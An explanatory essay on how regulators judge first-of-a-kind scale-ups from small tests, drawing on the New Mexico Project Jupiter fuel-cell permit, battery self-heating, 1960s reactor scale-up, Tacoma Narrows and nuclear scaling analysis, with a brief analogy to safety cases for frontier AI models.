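# How regulators judge first-of-a-kind scale-ups when only small-scale evidence exists

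## What a regulator decides when nothing of the proposed size exists

A first-of-a-kind scale-up is a plant or system larger than any of its design that people have tested, or one that combines more units than anyone has run in one place. Its developer often needs a regulator's permission to build it. Full-scale evidence cannot exist until the system is built, so the regulator has to judge it from small-scale evidence. Nuclear regulators have long faced this problem, and it now also arises with large battery installations and fuel-cell power stations. Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models face a version of it each time they plan a model much larger than the last.

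A current case in New Mexico shows how wide the gap can be. Project Jupiter, a planned campus of AI data centres in Doña Ana County, would be powered by fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas through an electrochemical reaction instead of burning it. Oracle (2026), which is developing the project with BorderPlex Digital Assets, announced in April that the fuel cells would replace the gas turbines and diesel generators planned earlier. The New Mexico Environment Department's July draft of the *New Source Review Permit* (2026) covers up to 2,275 clusters of Bloom Energy fuel cells, with a combined capacity of 2,462 megawatts. That is not far short of the whole grid of El Paso Electric, the regional utility. Wallack put that grid at about 2,900 megawatts in *Issues with Air Permit*, a public comment on the application.

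Wallack also objected to the emission tests behind the application, which, according to the comment, covered only a 65-kilowatt unit in three four-hour runs. The station would mostly use 325-kilowatt servers, with some of 260 kilowatts. These are exactly five and four times the size of the tested unit, so it was probably one module of a server. The state had a contractor review recent emission tests of such fuel cells, so the evidence may be broader than the comment suggests. But if the 65-kilowatt figure is right, the station would have about 37,900 times the output of the tested unit.

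That figure is a scale-up ratio, which is the proposed size, number or exposure divided by the largest that anyone has tested. It means little until one names the quantity, since the ratio for hours of running is quite different. The tests lasted twelve hours in all, while the station would run all 8,760 hours of the year and the operator would replace its power modules about every five years. A module near the end of its life would have run some 3,650 times as long as the tests did. Wallack gave another ratio, calling the station 1,000 times larger than the largest existing Bloom installation. That would make the largest one about 2.5 megawatts, which is hard to reconcile with Hitchens's report in *Project Jupiter Ditches Gas Turbines for Fuel Cell Microgrid to Power AI* that Bloom was already deploying 1.2 gigawatts across Oracle's US sites. The station is therefore new in how many Bloom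 units it would put on one site, rather than in the units themselves.

### What a permit settles, and who has to prove it

A permit is permission to build and run a stated thing, in a stated place, within stated limits. Under New Mexico's rule for areas that breach air standards, for example, a company can neither build nor operate a new source of pollution until it has its permit (New Mexico Environment Department, 2022). Project Jupiter lies just outside such an area and has applied for a construction permit under a different rule, but it is also waiting for its permit. Gentin (2026) reported in November 2026, in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*, that the buildings already standing on the campus had no power.

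The July draft permit specifies the equipment and the corners of the site. It also limits how many tons of each pollutant the plant may emit per year, how much gas it may use, and how much electricity it may generate. The operator may not install anything else that pollutes, and each condition has the force of a regulation. The permit would have no expiry date, so a decision based on twelve hours of testing could stand for decades.

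Some harms fall outside the regulator's decision. The largest emission figure in the draft, 8.8 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, is included only for reporting purposes, although it was the first thing Wallack objected to. Anyone judging a scale-up has to know which harms the law tells the regulator to weigh, because the small-scale evidence needs to hold at full scale only for those.

The burden of proof lies with the applicant. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Administrative Record Index* (2026) lists a 648-page application filed in April, two rounds of questions from the state in May, the answers, a revised application and the contractor's review. The applicant's consultants modelled how the exhaust would spread, and the state's own staff reviewed the modelling. Normally a regulator would also look at how a plant had performed in earlier tests, but the department's *Statement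 of Basis* (2026), which explains the draft permit, contains no test results because nobody has built the plant. The department relied on the modelling instead and concluded that "the permit can be issued based on this modeling analysis."

The forecast for Project Jupiter has changed. Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reports that in October, department staff noted that newer modelling had doubled some estimates of pollutant concentrations. The same month, the developers offered an enforceable cap on the station's operating output, which Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%, Including Greenhouse Gases* presented as a response to the state's questions and to public comment. If emissions fall in proportion to output, the cap would be roughly 1,600 megawatts, still about 25,000 times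 the output of a 65-kilowatt unit. By early November, the state and the developers had both asked to delay the public hearing.

### A number to meet, or an argument to make

A regulator can define what the applicant must prove in two broad ways. One is a prescriptive rule, which sets a number or requires a design feature, and the applicant shows that the plant complies. New Mexico's air rules largely work this way. A plant of this type avoids a stricter review, known as Prevention of Significant Deterioration, if it would emit less than 250 tons a year of each regulated pollutant. Of the pollutants that the draft limits, carbon monoxide is closest to that threshold, at 161.2 tons.

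With such rules, anyone can check the arithmetic, and two applicants with the same numbers get the same answer. But in a scale-up, the applicant's number is a prediction from small tests. If the finished station gave off 56 percent more carbon monoxide per unit of electricity than the draft allows for, it would cross the 250-ton line at full output. The rule contains no test of how likely that is. Rules are also written around the technologies their writers knew. When the department went through the federal emission standards for new industrial sources, it found standards for gas turbines and diesel engines but none that applied to this plant.

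The alternative is a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has four parts:

- objectives, such as keeping the yearly probability of a disaster below a stated figure
- arguments that the system meets those objectives
- evidence for the arguments
- a scope, meaning the conditions under which the whole case holds

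The developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker accepts or rejects it. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. The developer must explain why the tests it ran or the standards it followed show that the system is safe, not just list them.

That requirement makes a safety case useful for scale-ups. The argument has to include a step from "the small one behaved well" to "the large one will", and once the developer has written it down, a reviewer can challenge it. Safety cases arose partly for similar reasons. Buhl and colleagues recount that industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport used to rely on design rules, and that after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that following rules did not push companies to examine the safety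 of their systems as a whole.

Safety cases have critics too, who say that a long, well-organised document can give false assurance because an adequate case is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Prescriptive rules and safety cases also differ less than they seem to. New Mexico's limits are prescriptive, but the claim that a small unit's emissions predict a huge station's is an argument, whether or not anyone presents it as one.

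### Larger units, more copies, new arrangements

A proposal can go beyond its evidence by making the unit larger. Suppose a company has run a 10-megawatt experimental reactor and applies to build a 300-megawatt one. If it doubles every dimension of the reactor vessel, the volume grows eightfold but the surface only fourfold, so each cubic metre has half as much surface through which to lose heat. Cooling that was easily sufficient in the small reactor may be inadequate in the large one. The reviewer therefore needs to know how much the larger size changes the physical behavior inside the reactor.

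A developer can also keep the unit as it is and install more copies, as with the fuel cells. Each copy should behave much as the tested unit did, but the operator multiplies the measured emissions, and any error in them, by thousands. Random differences between units mostly cancel out in the total, but if the tested unit was cleaner than the typical one, every copy adds to the underestimate. Many units can also fail for one shared reason, which is called common-cause failure. At Project Jupiter, all the gas would pass through about 95 central units that remove sulphur, and a fault in one could affect many fuel cells together.

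Batteries are a clear example of a new arrangement or setting. Suppose a manufacturer has set fire to one storage unit standing alone in the open, and a developer now wants to place forty of them in rows a few feet apart. The danger is thermal runaway, in which a battery cell heats itself faster and faster until it vents gas or burns. Each unit is the same size as the one tested, but the test had no nearby units for the fire to spread to.

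Most real proposals mix these. Project Jupiter mainly involves adding copies, but its 2,275 exhaust stacks would share a site roughly a kilometre wide, and people downwind would breathe the combined plumes, so the arrangement matters too. Separating the parts is useful because they call for different evidence. Burning a hundred more battery units one at a time would reveal a good deal about how much units vary but almost nothing about whether fire spreads between them.

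### Who decides

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has its own technical staff, licenses commercial reactors. Local fire and planning authorities usually decide on battery installations, and many of them will never have handled a large one before. Fuel-cell stations go to state agencies, some responsible for air pollution and others for the siting of energy facilities. The Connecticut Siting Council's *Petition No. 1278B* (2023) concerned a 2,000-kilowatt Bloom fuel-cell facility at a site of the medical-device company Medtronic. New Mexico's air bureau is dealing with Bloom's technology at about 1,200 times that capacity.

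For AI models, the decision rests mostly with the developers. A company evaluates its own model, and its executives or board decide whether the results are good enough. Buhl and colleagues want independent reviewers to examine the developer's safety case, and they discuss how regulators could use such cases too. Without outside scrutiny, it is up to the company whether to treat its system as unsafe until shown otherwise.

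### The same question for AI models

The size that matters most for AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The model is a network with a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts using data. A common approximation is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model with one trillion parameters and 10^26 operations of training compute, which by this approximation would train on about 17 trillion tokens.

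An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^27 operations is one order of magnitude above that model and 10^28 is two. The fuel-cell ratio of 37,900 is about four and a half orders of magnitude. This larger ratio does not make the power station the bolder step, because its developers propose to repeat a unit that already runs. Ten times the training compute produces a different model, which is a larger unit in the terms used above. Nobody has examined that model, and it may be able to do things the smaller one could not. Release then adds the other two kinds of scale-up, because the company runs many identical copies, which share any flaw, and opens them to users who will try things no tester thought of.

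Once training ends, AI developers can run evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) on the full-size model before releasing it, whereas nobody can measure the exhaust of an unbuilt power station. But developers have only smaller models to go on when they decide whether to start the training run, how closely to guard the model while it trains, and which safeguards to have ready. Buhl and colleagues write mainly about deployment, though they note that a safety case could also inform the decision to begin training. Their sketch allows only for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and in the software around it, and for further training on the order of a tenth of the original compute. Beyond those limits, which a model with ten or a hundred times the compute would far exceed, the developer must write a new case.

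### The order of the work

In any field, making or judging such a case follows much the same order. The first step is to identify which quantities exceed those tested, and by what ratio. For Project Jupiter, that means at least the output, the hours of running and the number of stacks on one site. The applicant then has to show that the test results apply at larger scale, giving a reason why a measurement on a 65-kilowatt unit should hold for a server, a cluster and a station. Where the reason is weak, the applicant and the regulator choose further evidence, such as a test of a single physical process, a fire test with several units side by side, or a full-size prototype.

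The regulator deals with the remaining uncertainty by setting a margin, a deliberate gap between the predicted value and the limit, and by attaching conditions such as the output cap now being offered in New Mexico. Finally, the regulator can approve the project in stages. The developer builds or runs part of it and reports the results, and work stops at each hold point until the regulator or another named reviewer agrees that it can continue.

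## Working out what changes with size

A scale-up ratio measures how far a proposal goes beyond the tests, but not whether the extra size is dangerous. To find that out, the applicant has to identify, for each hazard, the process that drives it and the process that limits it. If both grow at the same rate with size, the small test is a fair guide to the large plant. If the driving process grows faster, it exceeds the limiting process at some size, and a test below that size may not reveal the danger.

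### Heat and the surface that sheds it

The simplest case is a solid block that produces heat evenly throughout and loses it through its surface. As with the reactor vessel described earlier, the heat grows with the cube of the length but the surface grows only with the square (the square-cube relation). If the sides are twice as long, each unit of surface has to release twice as much heat, and heat from the centre has to travel twice as far. The temperature difference between the centre and the surface is therefore four times as large.

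| Length of each side | Surface | Heat produced | Heat per square metre of surface | Temperature gap from centre to surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

The same arithmetic can start from the power output. Scaling a 10-megawatt reactor up to 300 megawatts, with the same shape and the same power per cubic metre, multiplies the heat by 30. The lengths grow about 3.1 times and the surface area about 9.7 times, so the reactor produces about 3.1 times as much heat per square metre of vessel surface.

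Designers avoid this by dividing up the heat source. A typical power reactor's core consists of thousands of thin fuel rods with coolant flowing between them. A larger core has more rods, so the cooled surface can grow as fast as the heat output. But the square-cube relation applies again if the rods melt into a single mass, so a reviewer has to work through it for the plant after an accident as well as for the plant as designed.

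Strength follows a similar rule. A structure's weight grows with its volume, while its strength depends on its cross-sectional area. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006) recounts Galileo's stories of large ships and obelisks that broke up spontaneously, although their builders had carefully copied the proportions of smaller ones that held.

### Why a stack of cells ignites where one cell survives

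Slow chemical reactions inside a lithium-ion cell can produce heat even when nobody is using it, and they speed up as the cell warms. A pile of cells in a warm place either settles slightly above the temperature of its surroundings or goes into thermal runaway. The physicist David Frank-Kamenetskii worked out where the boundary lies for a body that loses heat by conduction. *Equation informed time reparametrization for physics informed neural networks* (2026) gives the key quantity, δ, in a form equivalent to this:

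δ = (E / RT²) × (HZa² / κ) × e^(−E/RT)

- a is half the width of the body.
- κ is its thermal conductivity, or how easily heat passes through it.
- T is the temperature of the surroundings, in kelvin.
- E is the activation energy, which sets how strongly the reaction responds to temperature, and R is the gas constant.
- H is the heat that the reaction releases and Z is a constant for its speed. Together with the exponential term, they give the heat that each cubic metre produces at temperature T.

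Multiplying that heat by a²/κ gives, apart from a constant factor, how much hotter the centre must be than the surface to conduct the heat away. A temperature rise of RT²/E makes the reaction about 2.7 times faster. So δ compares the rise needed to remove the heat with the rise that speeds up the reaction by that factor. Above a critical value of δ, warming increases heat production more than heat loss, and the temperature never settles. That value is 0.88 for a wide, flat slab and 2.52 for a cube.

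Since a is squared, doubling the size quadruples δ. To stay below the critical value, the larger body needs surroundings cool enough to slow the reaction to about a quarter of its speed.

Researchers tested this on small Sanyo cells of the kind used in consumer electronics, charged to 30 percent, the most that air-freight rules allowed. They wired one to four cells together and put them in an oven at a fixed temperature. If the cells did not ignite, they tried fresh ones at a temperature 10 °C higher; if they did, they went 10 °C lower, and then narrowed the range further. After 35 runs, the critical oven temperatures were 165.5 °C for one cell, 157 °C for two, 155 °C for three and 153 °C for four, with errors of 2 to 3.5 °C. *Equation informed time reparametrization for physics informed neural networks* cites the one-cell and four-cell figures as an application of Frank-Kamenetskii's theory.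 At 162 °C, hot enough to ignite four cells together, a single cell warmed slightly and then cooled back to the oven temperature.

With the activation energy that the researchers derived, the reaction at 153 °C runs at only about a sixth of its speed at 165.5 °C, yet four cells still could not get rid of the heat. Without the wire, the swelling cells lost contact with one another, and stacks of three or four did not ignite even at the critical temperature for two. The relevant size is therefore that of the body that shares its heat, which depends on how the cells are packed.

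The researchers then used the formula to predict a critical temperature of 114 ± 11 °C for a 1,000-litre recycling bin full of such cells. If the cells filled the bin completely, it would hold nearly 59,000 of them, about 14,700 times as many as the largest stack tested. The formula uses length, however, and the bin is only 20 to 30 times as large in length. The researchers estimated that a pile would need a length of more than 52 metres to ignite at 40 °C, which is beyond any realistic store. This is reassuring for sound cells at 30 percent charge but less so for damaged or fully charged ones, and nobody had checked the prediction with a large pile.

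Simulations have covered larger piles than oven experiments have. *Self-heating ignition of large ensembles of Lithium-ion batteries during storage*, by He, Hu and colleagues, models piles of one to five million cells. Ignition starts at the central cell while the outer surfaces are still at ambient temperature, so a thermometer on the outside of such a pile would give no warning.

The direction of the effect also depends on where the heat comes from. In *Propensity to self-heating ignition of open-circuit pouch lithium-ion battery pile*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021) put piles of flat cells on a hot plate instead of in an oven. The plate temperature needed for ignition rose slightly as the pile got taller, the opposite of the oven result. A likely reason is that the upper cells were in cooler air and carried heat away from the lower ones. An applicant who applied the oven law to a pile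 next to a hot wall would be using it outside the conditions where it holds.

### Reactors that outgrew their containment

American reactors grew quickly in the 1960s. Large units cost less per kilowatt, so manufacturers scaled up the components without waiting for experience with smaller plants, a practice known as "design by extrapolation". In NRC's *The Nuclear Industry and the Bandwagon Market*, the historian J. Samuel Walker describes how vendors moved from designs of 500 megawatts of electricity to 800 and then 1,000 while operating experience was still limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less. A New Jersey utility ordered the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in 1963. By the time it began commercial operation in 1969, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and licensed reactors, had issued construction permits for 38 larger ones. The two reactors that the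 Tennessee Valley Authority announced for Browns Ferry in 1966 were to produce 1,065 megawatts each.

That is a scale-up ratio of about five, far below Project Jupiter's 37,900. But here the units themselves grew, and a factor of five was enough to undermine the main safety assumption. The AEC had assumed that the containment building around the reactor would hold as a last, independent barrier even if everything inside it failed.

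A few hours after a reactor shuts down, its fuel still produces heat at about 1 percent of full power. Because a reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, this is about 6 megawatts of heat in a plant that generates 200 megawatts of electricity, and more than 30 in one the size of a Browns Ferry unit. Vendors had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. If the cooling failed, the fuel could melt through the steel pressure vessel and then the concrete floor, which engineers called the China syndrome. It could also react with water and cause a steam explosion. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists later warned that molten fuel also releases gases as it eats into concrete, and judged that the smaller containment buildings would probably rupture.

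The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, connected core melts to loss of containment in 1966. David Okrent, who chaired the committee that year, later searched its records to find out when this happened. Jordan (1983), in *Book Reviews*, recounts that Okrent found minutes from November 1965 in which the committee still assumed that the two events were independent. By June 1966, a subcommittee was discussing what a large mass of molten fuel would do to the containment. Walker's account for the NRC agrees on the date. Two applications, Dresden III in Illinois and Indian Point II in New York, were going through routinely until that June, when committee members asked about a core melt and did not get satisfactory answers. They raised the issue even though Dresden III was identical to a reactor that the AEC had already approved.

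Losing independence can make a combined failure much more likely. Suppose the yearly chance of a core melt is one in 10,000, and the chance that the containment fails for an unrelated reason is one in 100. The yearly chance of both is then one in a million. If the melt itself breaks the containment, the chance of both is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher, although neither part has become less reliable.

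The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards approved both plants with better emergency cooling and drafted a letter urging the AEC to find designs that could survive a core melt. The commissioners, worried about public alarm, asked the committee to hold the letter back while a task force studied the problem. The committee still made its main point in its *Report on Reactor Safety Research Program* (1966), a letter that Okrent signed in October. In it, the committee asked for prompt research on large masses of molten fuel and for new safeguards in case emergency cooling failed.

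The task force had twelve members, half of them from industry. In October 1967 it reported that nobody could be certain that existing containment buildings would hold, but it recommended only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on designs to withstand a melt. After that, the safety of large reactors depended mainly on emergency cooling, which engineers had tested only in small experiments.

The size limit came later. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Power Levels of Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (1973) capped new applications at 3,800 megawatts of heat, or roughly 1,300 megawatts of electricity. The largest plants then proposed were about that size, so the cap prevented further growth but did not require smaller plants. Besides responding to the containment problem, the regulators wanted standard designs, because each new size took a great deal of work to review, and they wanted experience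 with large plants before allowing larger ones. In a December revision, the Atomic Energy Commission (1973) noted that the first plants of the 1,100-megawatt class were only then starting up. It kept the cap until at least January 1979 and promised to examine the operating history of large plants before raising it. The regulators could reasonably have expected to have that evidence thirteen years after the first orders for large reactors, but they had issued the permits long before then.

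### Tacoma Narrows and the study by Sibly and Walker

Bridge builders had already learned that a run of successes can hide a growing danger. Paul Sibly, in a 1977 doctoral thesis, and Sibly's adviser, Alastair Walker, studied large metal bridges that had collapsed. The engineer Henry Petroski writes in American Scientist that Sibly was mainly concerned with failures caused by extending existing methods to new situations. In such cases, the first designers of a type of bridge allow generously for what they do not know. Their bridges stand, and later designers make them longer or lighter. Eventually, an effect too small to matter in the early bridges causes a new one to collapse.

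The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, neglected how wind can set a deck moving. Designers of the 1930s treated wind mainly as a steady sideways push. They had also found that a long suspension bridge needs less stiffening than their predecessors thought, because the weight of the deck and the pull of the cables help keep it in shape. The George Washington Bridge in New York, which opened in 1931 with a span nearly twice the previous record, stood steady without a stiffening truss, but it was wide and very heavy.

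The Tacoma Narrows Bridge carried two lanes of traffic on a deck 39 feet wide, stiffened by solid steel girders only 8 feet deep. Its main span of 2,800 feet was 72 times the deck's width and 350 times the girders' depth. At the Golden Gate Bridge, which opened in 1937, those ratios were about 47 and 168. Tacoma Narrows was much more slender, but its main span was a third shorter than the Golden Gate's, so comparing spans alone would not have shown anything new about the design.

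The deck rippled in moderate winds from the start, and drivers sometimes saw the cars ahead of them sink out of sight. On 7 November 1940, four months after the opening, the wind blew at about 40 miles an hour, and its steady push was much less than the designers had allowed for. The rippling turned into twisting. As the deck tilted, it changed the flow of air around it so that each twist drew more energy from the wind. A stiffer or heavier deck would have been harder to twist. This one gained more energy in each cycle than it lost, so the motion grew until the centre span tore apart and fell into the water.

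Some engineers had seen wind do this long before. In 1854, a storm wrecked the deck of the suspension bridge at Wheeling, West Virginia, which had the longest span in the world when it opened in 1849. Petroski (1995) argues in *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures* that engineers seem to heed such lessons least during long periods of rapid technical progress. Both Tacoma Narrows and the reactor orders of the 1960s fit that pattern.

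### Does a bridge type fail every thirty years?

Sibly and Walker also noticed that their collapses came about 30 years apart. The usual list is the Dee bridge in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and several steel box-girder bridges around 1970. The gaps are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. If collapses came at random at the same average rate, the chance of four consecutive gaps all falling between 28 and 33 years would be about one in 75,000. Either the spacing has a real cause, or the people who drew up the list had many collapses to choose from.

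Selection is the better explanation for most of the regularity. Sibly set out to study failures of extended designs, so it is not a finding that all the cases involved them. The cases also don't show how often such designs fail, because nobody counted the ones that stood. The Wheeling failure of 1854 belongs in the same class, and adding it to the list breaks the regular spacing. Even a full database would need careful interpretation. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* describes one in which New York probably stood out because it reported its failures more diligently, and in which the count for 1993 was almost twice that of any other year.

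The pattern did produce a forecast, which is a fairer test. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reports Petroski's prediction that a major cable-stayed bridge, in which cables run straight from the towers to the deck, would fail catastrophically around 2000. In American Scientist's *Past and Future Failures* (2004), Petroski instead offered footbridges as the latest example. The best known, London's Millennium Bridge, swayed alarmingly under its first crowds in 2000 but did not fall. Discover later suggested that a collapse in 2007 might be the predicted one. The forecast is a weak test if it can be met by a different type of bridge, a different kind of failure or a collapse seven years late.

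A regulator can use the study without relying on a 30-year cycle. The useful part is the mechanism seen at Tacoma Narrows, which a reviewer can look for in any year. The idea that engineers forget, and that a new generation repeats its predecessors' mistakes, may still be partly right.

### Listing what might change

From these cases one can put together a short procedure for an applicant, or for a reviewer who wants to check the applicant's work:

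1. Write down every quantity that grows, with its ratio, and every quantity that stays the same. Include proportions such as slenderness. In the 1960s, the important entry was the containment volume, which did not keep pace.
2. For each hazard, name what drives it and what holds it in check, and work out how each depends on size. If one grows with the cube of the length and the other with the square, calculate the size at which they meet.
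3. Go back to the effects that designers of the small version left out as negligible, and estimate them again at full size.
4. Look for safeguards that the case treats as independent, and ask whether the larger hazard could defeat two of them at once.
5. Note what else changes because of the size. Larger reactors needed thicker steel in their pressure vessels, for example, and the advisory committee was unsure how it would behave.
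6. Mark each answer as measured, calculated or assumed. The assumed ones show where to test next.

The work costs little compared with building anything, and it can show that a modest ratio matters more than a huge one. But it depends on someone thinking of the right entry. The Happy Pontist's *Failed Bridges* (2010) quotes the engineer Joachim Scheer, who found hardly any collapse that more detailed calculation would have prevented. People had either overlooked a possibility entirely or been plainly rash. The 1967 task force had twelve specialists and a year to think about molten cores, but by Walker's account for the NRC, they failed to take into account what happens when hot zirconium, the metal around the fuel, reacts with steam. The reaction gives off heat and hydrogen, and can begin well below the metal's melting point.

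Outsiders who are free to ask awkward questions help with this, although applicants may resent them. When the advisory committee suggested that a pressure vessel might burst, one industry representative asked, "Is this just thinking up things to protect against?" In a sense, that was the committee's job. But no committee can list an effect that nobody has imagined. The second step also gives no answer where there is no theory of how the driver grows, as with abilities that have appeared suddenly in larger AI models.

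A list can also miss parts that the builders add to make the plant safer. In October 1966, while the AEC was setting up its task force, fuel partly melted in the small Fermi reactor in Michigan after two pieces of zirconium came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. The builders had installed the pieces to spread out molten fuel in an accident, but had not shown them on the construction drawings.

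## Showing that a small test stands for a large plant

Listing what changes with size can show an applicant where small tests might mislead, but not whether they do. Nuclear engineers have worked on that question for longer than most, because nobody will deliberately break a main pipe in a power reactor to study the effects. They run scaled tests, which are experiments on a smaller model of a system, designed so that the results apply at full size. The written argument that the results do apply is called the scaling analysis.

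Their main subject has been the loss-of-coolant accident. In a pressurised water reactor, pumps drive water through the core at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, and several loops of pipe carry it to the steam generators and back. If a large pipe breaks, most of the water flashes into steam and escapes in well under a minute, a phase called the blowdown. The fuel keeps producing heat, so emergency systems inject cold water. In many plants it enters through the cold legs, the pipes that return water to the reactor vessel. It must then fall through the downcomer, a ring-shaped gap between the vessel wall and the core, fill the bottom of the vessel and rise into the core from below. The main concern is how hot the metal cladding around the fuel gets before the water arrives.

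### Ranking the phenomena

No small facility can reproduce everything that happens in such an accident, so engineers first decide which inaccuracies are acceptable. They choose a measure of safety, usually peak cladding temperature. Then they divide the accident into phases, list the physical phenomena in each part of the plant, and rank them by their effect on that measure. The result is a phenomena identification and ranking table, or PIRT.

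Boyack, Duffey and colleagues (1988), in *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, describe one for a broken cold leg in a four-loop Westinghouse reactor. Six phenomena came out as important:

- the flow out of the break
- the heat stored in the fuel
- the behaviour of the pumps once steam mixes with the water
- bypass, in which escaping steam carries emergency water around the downcomer and out of the break
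- steam binding, in which steam that cannot get away fast enough holds back the water rising into the core
- gas that does not condense, such as nitrogen from the emergency tanks

The ranking rested on expert opinion, although the experts used a formal procedure to reach it. It also applies only to one accident in one type of plant. For example, a reactor with a one-inch hole instead of a broken main pipe loses pressure slowly, and different phenomena determine whether the core stays under water.

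### Matching a facility to a reactor, with numbers

Engineers next write down the balances of mass, energy and momentum for each part of the plant and divide every term by a typical value of the same kind. The units cancel, leaving pure numbers called dimensionless groups, each of which compares two effects. The δ in Frank-Kamenetskii's theory of self-heating is one such group. If a small and a large system obey the same equations, start from matching conditions and have equal values for every group, they behave alike, except that their lengths and times differ by fixed factors.

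APEX, a test facility at Oregon State University, shows how this works. It is a model of the AP600, a 600-megawatt Westinghouse design that relies on gravity instead of pumps to deliver emergency water. APEX has a quarter of the AP600's height and 1/48 of its flow area. Two groups determine most of the rest:

- Gravity against motion: gH / v², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, H is the height and v is the speed of the water.
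- Heat produced against heat carried away: P / (ρcAvΔT), where P is the power, ρ and c are the density and heat capacity of the water, A is the flow area and ΔT is how much the water warms up.

The matching then takes five steps:

1. The height is 1/4, so v² has to be 1/4 as well to keep the gravity group the same. The water moves at half speed.
2. Flow is area times speed: 1/48 × 1/2 = 1/96.
3. For the water to warm up by the same amount, the power has to fall in line with the flow, to 1/96.
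4. Time is distance divided by speed: 1/4 ÷ 1/2 = 1/2. An event that takes an hour in the AP600 takes thirty minutes in APEX.
5. Volume is height times area: 1/4 × 1/48 = 1/192.

These agree with the ratios for the facility in *System Scaling for the Westinghouse AP600 Pressurized Water Reactor* (Wulff and Rohatgi, 1998). Dividing everything by 192 would have given the model half the required power.

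Other dimensionless groups do not match. Shrinking a pipe to 1/48 of its flow area makes it about a seventh as wide, so each litre of water touches seven times as much metal. The water also passes through in half the time. If each square metre of wall gives off heat at the same rate as in the AP600, each litre in the model picks up about 3.5 times as much heat from the wall. A designer could correct this with wider pipes, but then the flow area would be wrong.

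Around 1990, Novak Zuber of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) organized this work into a method called hierarchical two-tiered scaling. The upper tier divides the whole plant into systems, components and finally single processes. Each process gets a group, which is the time the water stays in a component divided by the time the process needs to change it. In APEX, the core puts twice as much power into each litre as in the full plant, but the water stays half as long, so the ratio is the same. The lower tier then examines the local physics of only the processes that the upper tier has shown to be important. The engineering society ASME (2024) compares Zuber's method with a later one, fractional scaling, in which each group gives the share of a change, such as a fall in pressure, that one process causes.

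### What three imperfect models can do together

Westinghouse tested the AP600 design in APEX and in SPES-2, a facility in Piacenza, Italy. The NRC ran its own tests in APEX and in ROSA, a facility in Japan.

| Facility | Height | Flow area | Water volume | Power | Pace of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX | 1/4 | 1/48 | 1/192 | 1/96 | Twice as fast |
| ROSA | Full | 1/30.5 | 1/30.5 | 1/30.5 | Same |
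| SPES-2 | Full | 1/395 | 1/395 | 1/395 | Same |

Matching the gravity group at full height keeps the water moving at the same speed as in the plant, so ROSA and SPES-2 could each use a single ratio for area, volume and power. The drawback is that the pipes have to be thin. A full-height pipe with 1/395 of the flow area is about a twentieth as wide, and SPES-2's most serious distortion was too much heat stored in its metal.

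Wulff and Rohatgi calculated 127 groups for a one-inch break in the AP600 and counted 75 as important, meaning that each was more than a tenth as large as the largest group in the same equation. They called a group distorted if its value in a test facility was less than half or more than twice its value in the reactor. Of the 75, 23 were distorted in APEX, 21 in ROSA and 11 in SPES-2. The factor of two is a convention, and a factor of three would have roughly halved the counts.

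Still, only two of the important phenomena were distorted in all three facilities. If the distortions had fallen at random, this would have happened to about one of the 75 phenomena, so the distortions overlapped hardly more than chance would suggest. Only one of the two, a flow into the reactor vessel late in the accident, affected how much water stayed in the vessel. The error was on the safe side in ROSA and SPES-2, but its direction in APEX could not be determined from scaling alone.

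Building several facilities helps because nobody can separate the reactor's behaviour from the model's own faults using only one. If the same result appears in three facilities with different faults, it is unlikely to come from any single fault. This argument fails for faults that the facilities share. All three, for instance, distorted the resistance that determines how water divides between the interconnected loops.

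The results of a scaling analysis depend partly on the analyst's choices, however. Westinghouse had already published an analysis with 45 groups. When Wulff and Rohatgi applied their factor of two to Westinghouse's numbers, they found fifteen distorted groups in SPES-2 and twelve in APEX, whereas their own analysis had rated SPES-2 much better than APEX. They attributed such conflicts to their predecessors' choice of reference values and to groups that combined several phenomena. All this work came too late to change the tests. The NRC had Oregon State repeat the one-inch break with a hole less than half the area, to represent the AP600 better, but the scaling analysis still used the original test.

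A single ratio would be misleading for two other facilities, as it is for APEX. LOFT, in Idaho, was a small reactor with real nuclear fuel, which engineers usually describe as 1/50 scale. But it produced 50 megawatts of heat, about 1/68 of a 3,400-megawatt plant, and its fuel rods were less than half the usual length. The Oregon State facility for NuScale's small reactor grew out of one that the university had built for an earlier design. That earlier facility had a third of the full-size reactor's height and 1/254 of its volume, which implies 1/85 of its flow area. Events in it took the same time as at full size, so the water had to move at a third of the full-size speed to cover a third of the distance. Matching the gravity group alone would have given 0.58 of that speed, so the designers needed extra resistance in the loop to slow the water down.

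### One process at full size, or the whole plant in miniature

All of these are integral tests, which include the whole cooling system and so show how its parts affect one another. A separate-effects test isolates one process, such as water flowing down against rising steam. Because it leaves out the rest of the plant, engineers can sometimes run it at full size and over a wide range of conditions.

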